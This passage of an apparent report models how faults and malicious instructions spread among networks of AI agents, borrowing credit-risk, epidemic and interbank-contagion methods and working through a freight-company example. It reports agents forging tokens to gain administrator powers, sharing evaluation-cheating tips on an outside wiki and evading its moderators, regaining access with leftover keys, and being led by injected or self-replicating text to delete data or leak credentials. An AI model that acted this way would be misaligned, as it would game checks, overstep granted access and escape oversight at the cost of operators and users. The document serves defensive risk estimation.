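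An agent's nominal reach covers only the links it uses in ordinary work, while its stressed reach also covers every link that could become active when something goes wrong. Nagaraj and Lee compare the difference to undrawn credit lines. Suppose a bank has agreed to lend a company up to £10 million, and the company has borrowed £4 million. A company in trouble tends to borrow more before it defaults, so banking rules measure the bank's exposure as the £4 million plus a share of the unborrowed £6 million. This share is known as the credit conversion factor. At 50 per cent, the exposure is £7 million.

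Nagaraj and Lee propose a "capability conversion factor" for agents. It would cover dormant permissions, tools the agent has but doesn't call, and ways of gaining higher privileges, and it would be highest under attack. They leave open how to measure it. For an upper limit on what an agent can reach, it makes sense to set the factor to one, which means drawing links from what the agent's credentials allow and ignoring its logged activity.

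Even that may be too low, because an agent can acquire permissions that nobody gave it, whereas a borrower can't normally draw more than the bank agreed to lend. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents sent the package service a forged token, and because of a flaw the service returned a valid one with administrator powers. A company can allow for this by drawing extra versions of the map, each assuming that the agent has gained administrator control of one shared service.

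Several studies from 2026 suggest that the dormant part is large. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public programs that connect agents to databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools. For 81.5 per cent of them, the setup instructions asked for broader powers than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven asked for complete control of the database, though 31 of those only read rows and added new ones. In a demonstration, the researchers gave an administrator's credential to a reporting tool that was meant only to read data. Malicious text then led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses through the tool, and the database accepted the command because the credential permitted it.

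The figure of 81.5 per cent may be somewhat high, since the comparison leaves out queries that are set up only when the program runs. *SkillScope* (2026) found a much lower rate of over-privilege among agent skills, at 6,590 of 68,312, or about one in ten. But it counted a skill only after confirming a specific excessive action, whereas Ma and colleagues counted any request for a broader class of powers than the code needed. The higher figure is closer to what a map of stressed reach has to include.

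Unused permissions are also common in ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found that 789 cloud applications had an average of 683 permissions each and needed 2.4. Very broad grants to some applications inflate that average, but even the median application had nine and needed one. The excess is probably more dangerous in an agent, because ordinary software repeats the actions its programmers wrote, while an agent chooses its next step and may do something nobody has seen it do before.

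Screening out malicious add-ons does little to reduce reach. In the skill marketplace that *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) analysed, harmless-looking listings outnumbered suspicious ones four to one at the two highest levels of exposure. All these studies count what individual pieces of software may do. Calculating a figure for agents comparable to Heat-ray's 981 in 1,000 would require a map of a whole organisation, which companies have good reason not to share. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because the data amounted to a guide to breaking into it.

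### Links that no single company can see

A company that governs all the agents in a system can, in principle, map every link among them. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from two harder situations, in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules or agents operate on the open internet with no central authority. In both situations, other parties control part of the system that needs to be mapped.

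The freight company's map ends at the carrier and the customs broker. Suppose the carrier forwards its bookings to the broker, which uses them to prepare customs documents that the freight company's agents then read. An error in a booking could leave the company through the carrier and come back in the broker's documents, and the company would see only the two ends of that path. Jenkins and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, organisations analyse how one agent's failure could trigger others. They also point out that different parties may maintain the model, the tools and the downstream services in a single workflow, which makes the analysis hard for any one of them to complete.

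Sharing a supplier can connect companies that have no dealings with one another. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in the server that connects agents to Asana, a provider of work-management software. The flaw exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations, and probably none of them had mapped a link to the rest.

The cautious way to allow for such links is to draw all outside parties as one node and assume that anything sent to it can come out through any of its connections. This will overstate the reach, often by a lot. The company can separate a partner from that node once the partner answers a few narrow questions. Which of its other customers or suppliers receive anything based on our data? Can anything we send it change what it sends back? Does it keep our data apart from other customers'? A partner can answer these without revealing its internal map. If the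 carrier confirms that it sends nothing to the broker, the company can remove the path through both. The cautious version is still worth keeping, because the answer may be wrong or out of date.

### Links that agents make for themselves

The message board of July 2026 was an unplanned link that OpenAI's agents had made. They had also made one through a website outside the company, which a map of OpenAI's internal systems would not have included. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way to reach a backup page.

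Agents also create links by accident during routine work. Li and colleagues planted recognisable fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents ordinary tasks with no attacker involved. Some tasks asked only for a report, summary or script that could be produced without copying any credentials. Agents still carried credentials across a security boundary in 11.5 to 41.3 per cent of those runs, depending on the model. If the credentials had been real, anyone who could read the output could have used them. The test workspaces contained far more secrets than a typical office folder should, so these rates probably overstate how often this happens in practice, but they show that agents can leak credentials without malice or unusual ability. Explicit instructions cut the rate to 0.3 per cent in the best case, though their effect varied between models.

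No one can list in advance every link that agents might create, but a company can map where new links are likely to form. After the July case, the most useful rule is to treat any shared service that agents can write to, even if only by naming a directory, as a link among all its users. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) describes a large database to which this rule would apply, one that AI agents consult about a company's code. The database's tools connected through one shared session that did not check individual users' permissions, so any logged-in user could alter what all the agents read.

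This rule is easy to draw if the shared service is a node. For the freight company's 120 agents, that takes 240 arrows, one from each agent to the service and one back. Linking every agent directly to every other would give the same reach but take 14,280 arrows.

The map should treat an agent as holding any credential it can read. If the agent can also write to a shared folder, everyone who reads that folder, including agents that do not exist yet, should count as a possible holder too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a different OpenAI model regained administrator access on 19 July using signing-key material left over from earlier agents. An agent that can post to public websites also needs a link to the node for outside parties. Since any of this can change in a day, the map needs a date, and someone has to redraw it whenever an agent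 gains a tool or a credential.

Under these rules, if the freight company's package repository accepts files from agents, every agent can reach the other 119, and the map no longer distinguishes a dangerous agent from a harmless one. The company can still find out which shared services matter most by deleting them from the map one at a time and recalculating each agent's reach. If removing agents' write access to the repository brings most of them back to a reach of 20, the repository deserves attention first. If every agent's reach stays at 119 whatever is removed, the company can tell agents apart only by how likely each link is to carry harm.

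## Estimating spread from agent to agent

A map of links shows where harm can go, but to estimate how far it will go, an operator also needs each link's transmission probability. Good measurements of these probabilities are recent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies from 2024. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari got malicious text to copy itself between agents that exchange messages. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues placed a harmful image in one agent's memory, and it spread through a simulated population as agents met in pairs. Experiments from 2026 use newer models and report rates that operators can use in an estimate.

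### How often an instruction passes on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report the clearest rates of spread between agents in direct conversation. They used an automated search to find texts that an agent would adopt, act on and repeat to others. An agent carrying such a text exchanged messages with a fresh agent, and both then lost all memory except what they had saved in files. The newly affected agents then met other fresh agents.

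The first agent converted 61 per cent of those it met. Later agents converted 55 per cent if they had saved the text in their standing-instructions file, but only 17 per cent if they had saved it elsewhere, usually because they didn't bring it up at the next meeting. Since 88 per cent of later agents used the standing-instructions file, the overall rate after the first step was about one in two.

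That rate applies to susceptible models and fairly idle agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the texts on at all, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to its susceptibility. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because they got absorbed in the work and forgot to pass them on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped almost all transmission, even after a search for new texts that could get past it. When the texts had to travel as posts on a simulated social network, a search found none that spread by persuasion alone.

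Agents can also pass on instructions through shared files, without talking to each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates 36 small groups of people, each with a personal assistant that reads and writes files for its user but cannot contact the other assistants. One file contained a malicious instruction. When an assistant read an infected file, it adopted the instruction 69 per cent of the time if it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, 76 per cent on Kimi-K2.6, 94 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B and every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18 to 55 per cent of the files read by assistants that had not yet adopted the instruction were infected, depending on the model, and this limited the spread more than the assistants' resistance did.

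These adoption rates are probably near the upper limit, because the researchers tailored the instruction to each model and gave the attacker an outside service that restored the text when it degraded. Tailoring was cheap, though, with calls to the target model costing $1.71 for GPT-OSS-120B and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Unsafe behaviour can spread without an attacker when one agent continues unsafe work that another began. Wu and colleagues tested this in 20 scenarios with four model configurations. On normal tasks, agents took a prohibited action in at most 5 per cent of scenarios. When they were given a record containing a half-finished unsafe plan and told only to continue, they carried out the plan in 40 to 95 per cent of scenarios. Those rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful result directly, so tests that use only direct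 requests will understate transmission. The experiment covered a single step, and the range is rough because each scenario accounts for 5 percentage points.

### How often a mistake passes on

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

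They then fitted a transmission probability for each round of work. It was 0.92 in layered teams, where each agent hands its output to the next, 0.67 in teams with a central coordinator, and 0.37 in teams where everyone hears everyone. The error still spread in teams where everyone hears everyone, despite the lower probability, because each agent hears from many others and so has many chances per round to pick it up. Agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it, with a fitted chance of recovery of at most 2.5 per cent per round.

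The way an error was presented strongly affected how often it spread. A bare false claim inserted as a message reached the final product in at most 12 per cent of runs, except in one combination of framework and task, where the rate was 47 per cent. Adding a show of authority or urgency raised the rate to between 32 and 100 per cent. Accidental errors and deliberate deception therefore need separate transmission probabilities, even on the same link.

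Some evidence suggests that chains of agents correct mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents, in which each agent revised the answers before it, and scored the answers for unsupported claims from zero to one. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, but factual accuracy also slipped from 0.79 to 0.77.

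The design can't show that revision caused the improvement. The average score for the first position equals the average for GPT-5.3 to six decimal places, and the score for the third position equals that for LLaMA-3, so each model evidently always held the same position in the chain. LLaMA-3 may have scored better than GPT-5.3 in any position. The questions also covered subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, where every model can check what it reads against its own knowledge. An agent told that a data source has moved usually has nothing to check the message against, so Xie and colleagues' results are the better guide for a company's internal facts.

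### The claim of 87 per cent in four hours

Vendors and bloggers repeat a much more dramatic figure, that one compromised agent can corrupt 87 per cent of downstream decisions within four hours. VaryOn, which offers a risk score for networks of agents, gives no source for it. Nino's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* attributes it to simulations reported by the security company Obsidian Security and cited by another, Vectra AI. CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours*, a post on DEV Community, gives the same attribution in almost the same words.

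None of these accounts specifies the model, the number of agents, the links between them or what counted as a decision. No published experiment appears to support the figure. Spread on that scale is possible in a simulation, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the instruction reached 60 to 100 per cent of the assistants in groups of 30. But the share of agents harmed in four hours depends on how many links they have and how often they read one another's work. Without those details, a company can't adjust the 87 per cent to its own network, so the figure is unsuitable for an estimate.

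### From transmission to outbreak size

The branching ratio, β, combines the map with the measured rates. In the simplest case, it is the average number of links per agent, *c*, multiplied by the transmission probability, *q*:

*β = c × q*

The freight company's agents have four technical links each on average. Suppose that tests put the transmission probability on those links at 0.2. The branching ratio is then 0.8. One affected agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. Because each step is smaller than the last, the total stays finite:

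*average outbreak = 1 + β + β² + … = 1 / (1 − β)*

With β at 0.8, the average outbreak is 5 agents, including the first. The average rises steeply as β approaches 1, reaching 10 agents at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95.

If β is above one, each step is on average larger than the last until the harm starts running out of unaffected agents. Many outbreaks still die out early by chance, but some become large. To find the size of a large one, call the share of agents that it affects *S*. Each agent has on average β links that would carry the harm if the agent at the other end had it, and a share *S* of those agents do have it. So βS affected agents, on average, would pass the harm to any given agent. If links are random and independent, the chance that none does is e^(−βS). That must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − *S*, which gives

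*S = 1 − e^(−βS)*

Zero is always a solution to this equation. When β is above one, a second solution gives the size of a large outbreak. In a large random network, *S* is also the chance that an outbreak starting from a random agent becomes large. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the threshold in terms of contacts. An instruction tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/*q* others, which is more than two at their measured rate of about one in two.

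### Adding messages that persuade

The freight company's agents can also send text to eight others each. A compromised agent might use this to talk another into a harmful action that the second agent has every permission to take. Nagaraj and Lee treat such persuasion as a second channel with its own number of links and its own transmission probability. If one message link in twenty carries the harm, this channel contributes 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, and the total becomes

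*β = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2*

The solution for *S* is now 0.31, so there is roughly a 31 per cent chance that an outbreak reaches about 31 per cent of the agents, or 38 of the 120. Otherwise it dies out after reaching about 6 agents on average. The average over all incidents is about 16 agents, but few incidents would be close to that size.

Each channel looks safe when measured separately. A security team responsible for credentials and network access would find a ratio of 0.8 and might approve the deployment, and whoever handles the agents' messages would find 0.4 and might approve it too. Since only the sum has to exceed one for spread to continue, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that nobody can certify either channel without knowing the other's ratio. To bring the sum down to one without changing the technical links, the company would have to halve either the chance of persuasion, to 0.025, or the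 number of others each agent can message, to four.

Adding the two channels' ratios assumes that an agent affected through either channel can spread harm through both. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this may be false. An agent that was persuaded to take the harmful action may have no technical fault to pass on, only the persuasive message. In that case, whether the freight company is above the threshold depends on the larger of the two ratios, which is 0.8, so the company is below it. The message channel then raises the average outbreak from 5 agents to about 8, and large outbreaks do not occur.

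Which version applies depends on the harmful action. A persuaded booking agent that cancels one lorry adds no source to the technical channel, but one that writes a corrupted file to a folder that other agents read becomes a source on both channels. Nagaraj and Lee think the second case is usual where agents share a workspace, and the sum is in any case the safer number to plan with.

### Where the formula goes wrong

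The transmission probability for each link has to cover the same period as the estimate, which may include many messages. If an agent receives ten harmful messages over a link and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40 per cent, and the persuasion channel's ratio rises from 0.4 to 3.2. But if an agent that has resisted once will always resist, the probability stays at 5 per cent. Tests therefore need to expose the same agent repeatedly to show how the probability changes.

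The links are also probably not independent, particularly when all the agents run on one model. Suppose half of malicious instructions work well on the company's model, with a transmission probability of 0.3 on every technical link, and half work badly, with a probability of 0.1. The average is still 0.2, so the technical ratio still appears to be 0.8. But for the instructions that work well the ratio is 1.2, so large outbreaks are possible even without the message channel.

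The formula also assumes a single starting agent. For a failure that begins in several places, Nagaraj and Lee give a version in which a share *g* of the agents is affected at the outset:

*S = 1 − (1 − g) e^(−βS)*

If six of the freight company's agents read the same malicious email, *g* is 5 per cent. With β at 0.8, the harm reaches about 21 agents. With β at 1.2, it reaches about 53, and the chance that at least one of the six sets off a large outbreak is about 90 per cent.

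The mathematics describes very large networks, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that their results are design heuristics, not guarantees for a fleet of limited size. With 120 agents, links soon lead back to agents already affected, so the average of 5 is an upper limit. The threshold is also less sharp in a small fleet. In a random network of *n* agents, outbreaks go from small to large over a range of roughly n^(−1/3) on either side of one. For 120 agents this is about 0.2, so 0.8 and 1.2 are both at the edge of that range. Some outbreaks at 0.8 will be uncomfortably large, and those at 1.2 will vary widely around 38.

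*Share-Borne AI Virus* makes it possible to compare the formula with a simulated outbreak. In its larger experiment, the researchers gave infected files to 3 of 30 assistants and ran each model in three different groups. They counted how many others each early case infected, which gives a measured branching ratio. Putting that ratio into the formula, with *g* at 10 per cent, gives these predictions:

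| Model | Measured branching ratio | Share the formula predicts | Share infected in the runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 58% | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 70% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 71% | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 85% | 77–97% |

The prediction is within the observed range for one model, just below it for another and much too low for the other two. It is probably too low partly because an infected file can keep infecting assistants after its author has finished with it. One file in a DeepSeek run infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. In another run, the descendants of one starting file infected no assistants for 23 steps and then infected five more. The measured ratios are also uncertain because each is based on 19 to 30 early cases, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6.

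### Why a few well-connected agents matter

Across those 12 runs, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others, and the 20 per cent that infected the most others caused 69 per cent of all transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run. An average number of links does not show this kind of inequality.

Unequal links raise the branching ratio because harm that follows links doesn't arrive at agents evenly. An agent with 20 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a given link as an agent with two, and once affected it has far more ways to pass the harm on. The physicist Mark Newman worked out the consequence for epidemics on networks in 2002, in work that Nagaraj and Lee also draw on. If *k* is an agent's number of links and angle brackets denote an average over all agents, then

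*β = q × (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩*

Setting β to one gives the threshold for the transmission probability, ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). The subtraction removes the link by which the harm arrived, and the squaring gives the best-connected agents a lot of weight. For purely random links, β reduces to the earlier *c × q*.

Suppose the freight company has six coordinating agents with 23 technical links each, while the other 114 have 3 each. The average is still 4 and the transmission probability is still 0.2, but ⟨k²⟩ is now 35, so β is 0.2 × 31 / 4 = 1.55. Large outbreaks are now possible through technical links alone unless the transmission probability falls below 0.13. With random links, the threshold was 0.25.

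Hubs make large outbreaks easier to start but not necessarily bigger, and large outbreaks in this network are smaller than the ratio of 1.55 suggests. The equation for random links gives 61 per cent of the agents, or 74. A calculation that uses the actual numbers of links gives 19 per cent, or about 23 agents, because most agents have only three links and often aren't reached.

The starting point also matters more. By the same calculation, an outbreak that starts at one of the six coordinators has a 75 per cent chance of becoming large, against 16 per cent for one that starts at an ordinary agent. Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in two frameworks that use a central coordinator. In both, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of 10 per cent in one framework and 16 per cent in the other.

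On a map with directed links, an agent raises the ratio when it both receives from many others and sends to many others. A reporting agent that reads every table and writes only to its manager has many links and is likely to be affected, but it can spread little. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested 36 small groups in which every assistant was reachable from the starting file. When results from its four models were combined, no measure of network shape predicted how far the infection spread. Hubs are more likely to matter in larger networks, where harm cannot easily spread from one part to another without them.

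### Simulating spread on the actual map

The formula is useful before a company has a map, or as a check on whether the ratio is anywhere near one. Once a map exists, simulating spread on it is better, particularly if it has hubs, one-way links or barriers between groups of agents. The procedure is the reach calculation with chance added:

1. Choose the failure and the starting agent, and keep only the types of link that this failure can use.
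2. Give each link a transmission probability, based on tests of that type of link.
3. Follow the links outward from the starting agent, round by round, but draw a random number at each link to decide whether the harm passes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times from each starting agent, recording which agents the harm reached.

The simulation should include files and databases because they carry harm between agents, but the final count should include only agents. The most useful results are the full range of outbreak sizes and the agents that appear repeatedly in large outbreaks. VaryOn's page describes much the same method, also with 10,000 runs. The page's weakness is its unsupported 87 per cent figure, not the method. With 10,000 runs, chance in the simulation shifts an estimated probability of 1 per cent by only about 0.2 percentage points either way.

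Xie and colleagues offer a quicker calculation that needs no random draws. It tracks each agent's chance of being affected, *s*, from one round to the next:

*sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − q sⱼ(t))]*

Here δ is the chance that an affected agent recovers in a round, and the product Π runs over every agent *j* with a link to agent *i*. The first term covers affected agents that don't recover, and the second covers unaffected agents that receive the harm from at least one other agent. Under their rule, the harm grows early on only if *q* times the largest eigenvalue of the table of links exceeds δ. This eigenvalue measures how fast the number of paths grows with path length.

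That rule can mislead. In a strictly one-way chain of agents, every path ends, so the largest eigenvalue is zero and the rule predicts no growth, even though an error can still travel the length of the chain. The round-by-round calculation handles this correctly, but it produces averages, so it can't distinguish a moderate outbreak every time from an occasional large one.

Both methods can overstate spread if they ignore the order of events. Suppose the address agent corrupts a record at 09:00 and the invoice agent read that record at 08:55. The map has a path between them, but no harm has passed and none will until the invoice agent reads the record again. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a system for containing faults among agents, counts an output as affected only if the agent that produced it had read something that was already corrupted. In a smart-home service that the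 researchers ran, a corrupted schedule had affected 15 of 81 tasks by the time of a late alert. In seven other workflows, the fault had typically spread to about half its eventual extent by the time of the late alert. A company that logs what its agents read and when can replay a real day in the simulation, starting the fault at different hours.

Each simulation should also use a range of transmission probabilities, with all links of one type varied together because the agents share a model. In the freight company's random network, with the message channel contributing 0.4, a technical transmission probability of 0.1 gives an average outbreak of 5 agents. At 0.2, large outbreaks reach 38 agents, and at 0.3 they reach 77. More tests of real agents will narrow that range, but more simulation runs won't. About 250 test exchanges on one type of link would be enough to estimate a transmission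 probability of 0.2 to within about 0.05 either way.

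## Estimating losses among systems that depend on each other

When an operator stops an agent or switches off a service, the systems that relied on it receive less work than they need. Estimating that shortfall requires knowing how much work each system was due to receive, how much still arrives and how long the system can run without the rest. Estimating an outbreak requires different information.

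Economists' models of shortfalls among banks differ mainly in when one bank's trouble spreads to others. In a clearing model, a bank passes on whatever it cannot pay. In a threshold model, it passes on nothing until it fails, and then everything. In DebtRank, it passes on some of its distress before it fails.

### Paying the smaller of what is owed and what is there

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, modelled a group of firms that settle all their debts to one another at once. Each firm follows one rule:

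*payment = min(what the firm owes, its outside assets + what other firms pay it)*

A firm with several creditors of equal rank divides its payment among them in proportion to what it owes each. Every payment depends on other payments, so they all have to be calculated together.

Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 80 and C owes A 40. Their outside assets are 20, 10 and 10. We first assume that all three pay in full, then correct that assumption where it fails. A has its own 20 and C's 40, so it can pay only 60 of the 100 it owes. B then has its own 10 and A's 60, so it can pay only 70 of its 80. C has its own 10 and B's 70, so it can pay its 40 in full. A therefore receives the 40 we assumed, and no further corrections are needed.

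| Firm | Owes | Has | Pays | Keeps | Would have kept if A had paid in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

A falls 40 short, B falls 10 short and C doesn't fall short at all. The shortfall shrinks at each step because B had enough to spare to absorb 30 of the loss and C had enough to absorb the remaining 10.

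Clearing debts this way moves a loss around without enlarging it. The total loss grows only if failure destroys value. If administrators' fees consume a quarter of a failed firm's assets, A pays out 45 instead of 60. B then has 55 and pays out about 41. C still pays in full but keeps about 11 instead of 40, and the other 29 goes to fees. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) includes a similar cost. In its model, a bank that runs short of cash has to sell unfinished projects for a fraction of their worth, so the total loss is the original shock plus the value lost in the forced sales.

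Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an exception in which two solvent banks owe each other money, neither has spare cash, and each can pay only if the other does. It is consistent for both to pay, but also for neither to pay. Similarly, two agents that each wait for the other's output can get stuck after an outage, even if both are working properly. An estimate of recovery time should therefore include a check for loops of service links on the map.

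### Taking the customer database offline

To use the clearing model on a deployment, an operator has to replace money with work:

| In finance | In a deployment |
| --- | --- |
| Debt | Work that one agent or service owes another, such as bookings per hour |
| Outside assets | Work it can do without the others |
| Capital | Spare capacity, backlogs, checks and backups |
| Default | Delivering less than it owes |
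| Bankruptcy costs | Work that the stoppage itself ruins |

In the earlier freight company example, the operator revoked the address agent's credential at 10:00 but missed its two helpers until 14:00. Taking the whole customer database offline for those four hours instead would have stopped all three agents at once.

It would also have stopped most of the booking. Say the company has 20 booking agents that each make 30 bookings an hour, so they would normally make 2,400 bookings for the dispatch agents over the four hours. An old copy of the database, which the company keeps for reports, has the details of the regular customers who place 40 per cent of orders, so the booking agents can still make 960 of these bookings.

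The dispatch agents can work from the bookings alone for a few hours. They must supply the carrier with 2,400 loads and start with a backlog of 500 bookings from earlier in the day. The carrier must make 2,400 deliveries to recipients and has 1,000 loads waiting at its depot.

| Who | Owes | Receives | Buffer | Delivers | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booking agents | 2,400 | – | 960 (from the old copy) | 960 | 1,440 |
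| Dispatch agents | 2,400 | 960 | 500 | 1,460 | 940 |
| Carrier | 2,400 | 1,460 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 0 |

No recipient notices anything, but the 1,440 missing bookings appear in the accounts as a drop of 500 in the dispatch backlog and 940 in the depot's stock. The depot now holds 60 loads, so at a shortage of 360 an hour, a second outage that afternoon would affect recipients within ten minutes.

An outage therefore makes no deliveries late until the two buffers run out. Together they hold 1,500 loads, enough for 4 hours and 10 minutes. After that, each extra hour makes another 360 deliveries late, so an eight-hour outage would delay 1,380. An operator deciding at 10:00 whether to take the database offline needs to know this limit, and that it is much shorter on a day when the depot is half empty.

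The failed attempt to revoke the credential let through 160 wrong addresses and delayed 300 bookings. Taking the database offline would have prevented the wrong addresses but delayed 1,440 bookings. Which is worse depends on how much harm a wrong address does compared with a delayed booking, which can't be determined from the model. Making the database read-only, if that's possible, would probably be better than either, because the faulty agents couldn't write to it but the booking agents could still read from it.

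The table covers only one chain of work. The agents that send invoices and answer customers also stop when the database does, so they need their own rows. Some of their work can wait until the afternoon, but a customer who gets no answer may go to another company. That lost order is equivalent to a bankruptcy cost because later work can't recover it.

### Failing at a threshold

In the clearing model, a firm that receives slightly too little pays slightly too little. Many systems instead work normally up to some limit and then stop.

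Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, modelled banks that fail in this way. A bank fails when its losses on failed counterparties exceed its capital buffer, and its own creditors then lose everything they lent it. Each bank spreads its interbank lending evenly, so a bank that has lent to *j* others loses a share 1/*j* of that lending each time one of them fails. If *f* of them have failed, the bank fails when

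*f / j > capital buffer / interbank lending*

In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, interbank lending made up 20 per cent of each bank's assets and capital was worth 4 per cent, so the right-hand side is 0.2. A bank that has lent to four others or fewer would fail if any one of them did, and they call such a bank vulnerable. With five or more borrowers, it would survive any single failure.

Adding links therefore gives failures more ways to travel, but it also makes each loan smaller, so fewer banks are vulnerable. A failure can spread widely from one bank only if the vulnerable banks it reaches have links, on average, to more than one other vulnerable bank. This condition resembles the branching ratio. The protective effect of extra links has no equivalent in an epidemic, because meeting more people never makes someone less likely to catch a disease from a particular one of them.

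Gai and Kapadia simulated networks of 1,000 banks. For each average number of links, they generated 1,000 random networks and made one random bank fail in each. They counted it as contagion if more than 5 per cent of the banks failed. Contagion was most likely, at about 80 per cent, when banks had between three and four links on average. At each average above eight, it occurred in at most five of the 1,000 runs, but whenever it did, all 1,000 banks failed. With that many links, almost every bank can survive the failure of one borrower, but if failures do start to spread, those same banks have two or three borrowers fail at once.

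Someone who watched only the first 900 of those runs might have seen no contagion and concluded that the network was safe. Gai and Kapadia draw the same lesson for regulators, that a system's survival of past large shocks is a poor guide to whether it will survive the next one. Similarly, a deployment that has had a year of small outages that never spread can still have one that stops everything, particularly if the small outages all began in unimportant places.

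The threshold can be applied to agents by replacing lending with a service that an agent gets from several interchangeable suppliers. If a dispatch agent takes equal numbers of bookings from four booking agents and can tolerate losing 20 per cent of its bookings, the loss of any one booking agent stops it. With six booking agents, it would keep going. The freight company's agents average four technical links each, close to the number at which Gai and Kapadia found contagion most likely. This justifies a closer look, but their probability of contagion can't be applied directly to the company, because many of its links carry no essential service and it has only 120 agents, compared with 1,000 banks in their model.

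Real banks seem to be safer than these simulations suggest. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reports that researchers who fit threshold models to real interbank networks typically find little contagion. It gives two possible reasons why regulators worry anyway. Distress may pass between banks before any of them fails, and lending links may become dangerous only when combined with something else, such as a fall in the price of assets that many banks hold. In a study of Austrian banks, Caccioli and co-authors found that lending links and falling asset prices could each be harmless alone, but together could destabilise the system if the banks' other assets were similar enough.

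The real networks also had very uneven links, with a few hubs and many small banks. In simulations, networks of this shape survive the failure of a random bank better than networks with evenly distributed links, but survive the failure of a hub less well. A company that tests its deployment by switching off randomly chosen agents will therefore get reassuring results but learn little about what happens when a coordinator fails.

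### Passing on distress before failure

*DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a way to measure how much damage an institution could do even if no other institution failed. When a borrower weakens, its lenders become less likely to get their money back, so their loans lose value straight away. If a borrower loses 20 per cent of its capital, each lender marks down its loan by 20 per cent. A lender with capital of 10 that had lent 5 to this borrower loses 1, or 10 per cent of its capital, and its own lenders then mark down their loans to it.

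In the original method, an institution passes distress on only the first time it receives any. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, removed that restriction. Write *hᵢ(t)* for the share of its capital that institution *i* has lost by step *t*, and *Λᵢⱼ* for what *i* has lent to *j* divided by *i*'s capital. Their update rule is

*hᵢ(t+1) = min{1, hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1)]}*

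Each institution adds up the latest losses of its borrowers, weighted by how much it depends on each one. The minimum caps an institution's loss at 100%. An institution drops out of the sum once it has failed and its lenders have written off their loans.

The restriction matters whenever systems depend on each other in a loop. Suppose the freight company's booking agents lose 0.6 per cent of their output for every 1 per cent that the quoting agents lose, because customers book after they get a quote. The quoting agents lose 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent that the booking agents lose, because they base their prices on recent bookings. Now suppose a fault cuts the quoting agents' output by 20 per cent.

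The booking agents lose 12 per cent as a result, and the quoting agents then lose another 6 per cent, or 26 per cent in total. The original method stops there, because the quoting agents have already passed on their distress once. Under the revised rule, the extra 6 per cent causes the booking agents to lose 3.6 per cent more, and the losses continue in ever smaller steps until the quoting agents have lost about 29 per cent and the booking agents about 17. The original method gives the same answer as the revised one if there is only one path between the source of the shock and the affected institution, but otherwise its answer is too low.

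The steps shrink in this example, but they don't always. Bardoscia and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the largest eigenvalue of the table of dependences, the same kind of measure that Xie and colleagues used for errors. Losses eventually die away if the eigenvalue is below one, but if it is above one, any shock, however small, grows until at least one institution fails. For example, a deployment might have three groups of agents, each of which loses 0.6 per cent of its output for every 1 per cent that either of the others loses. No single dependence looks alarming, but the eigenvalue is 1.2. If all three groups lose 1 per cent, they lose another 1.2 per cent in the next round and 1.44 per cent in the one after.

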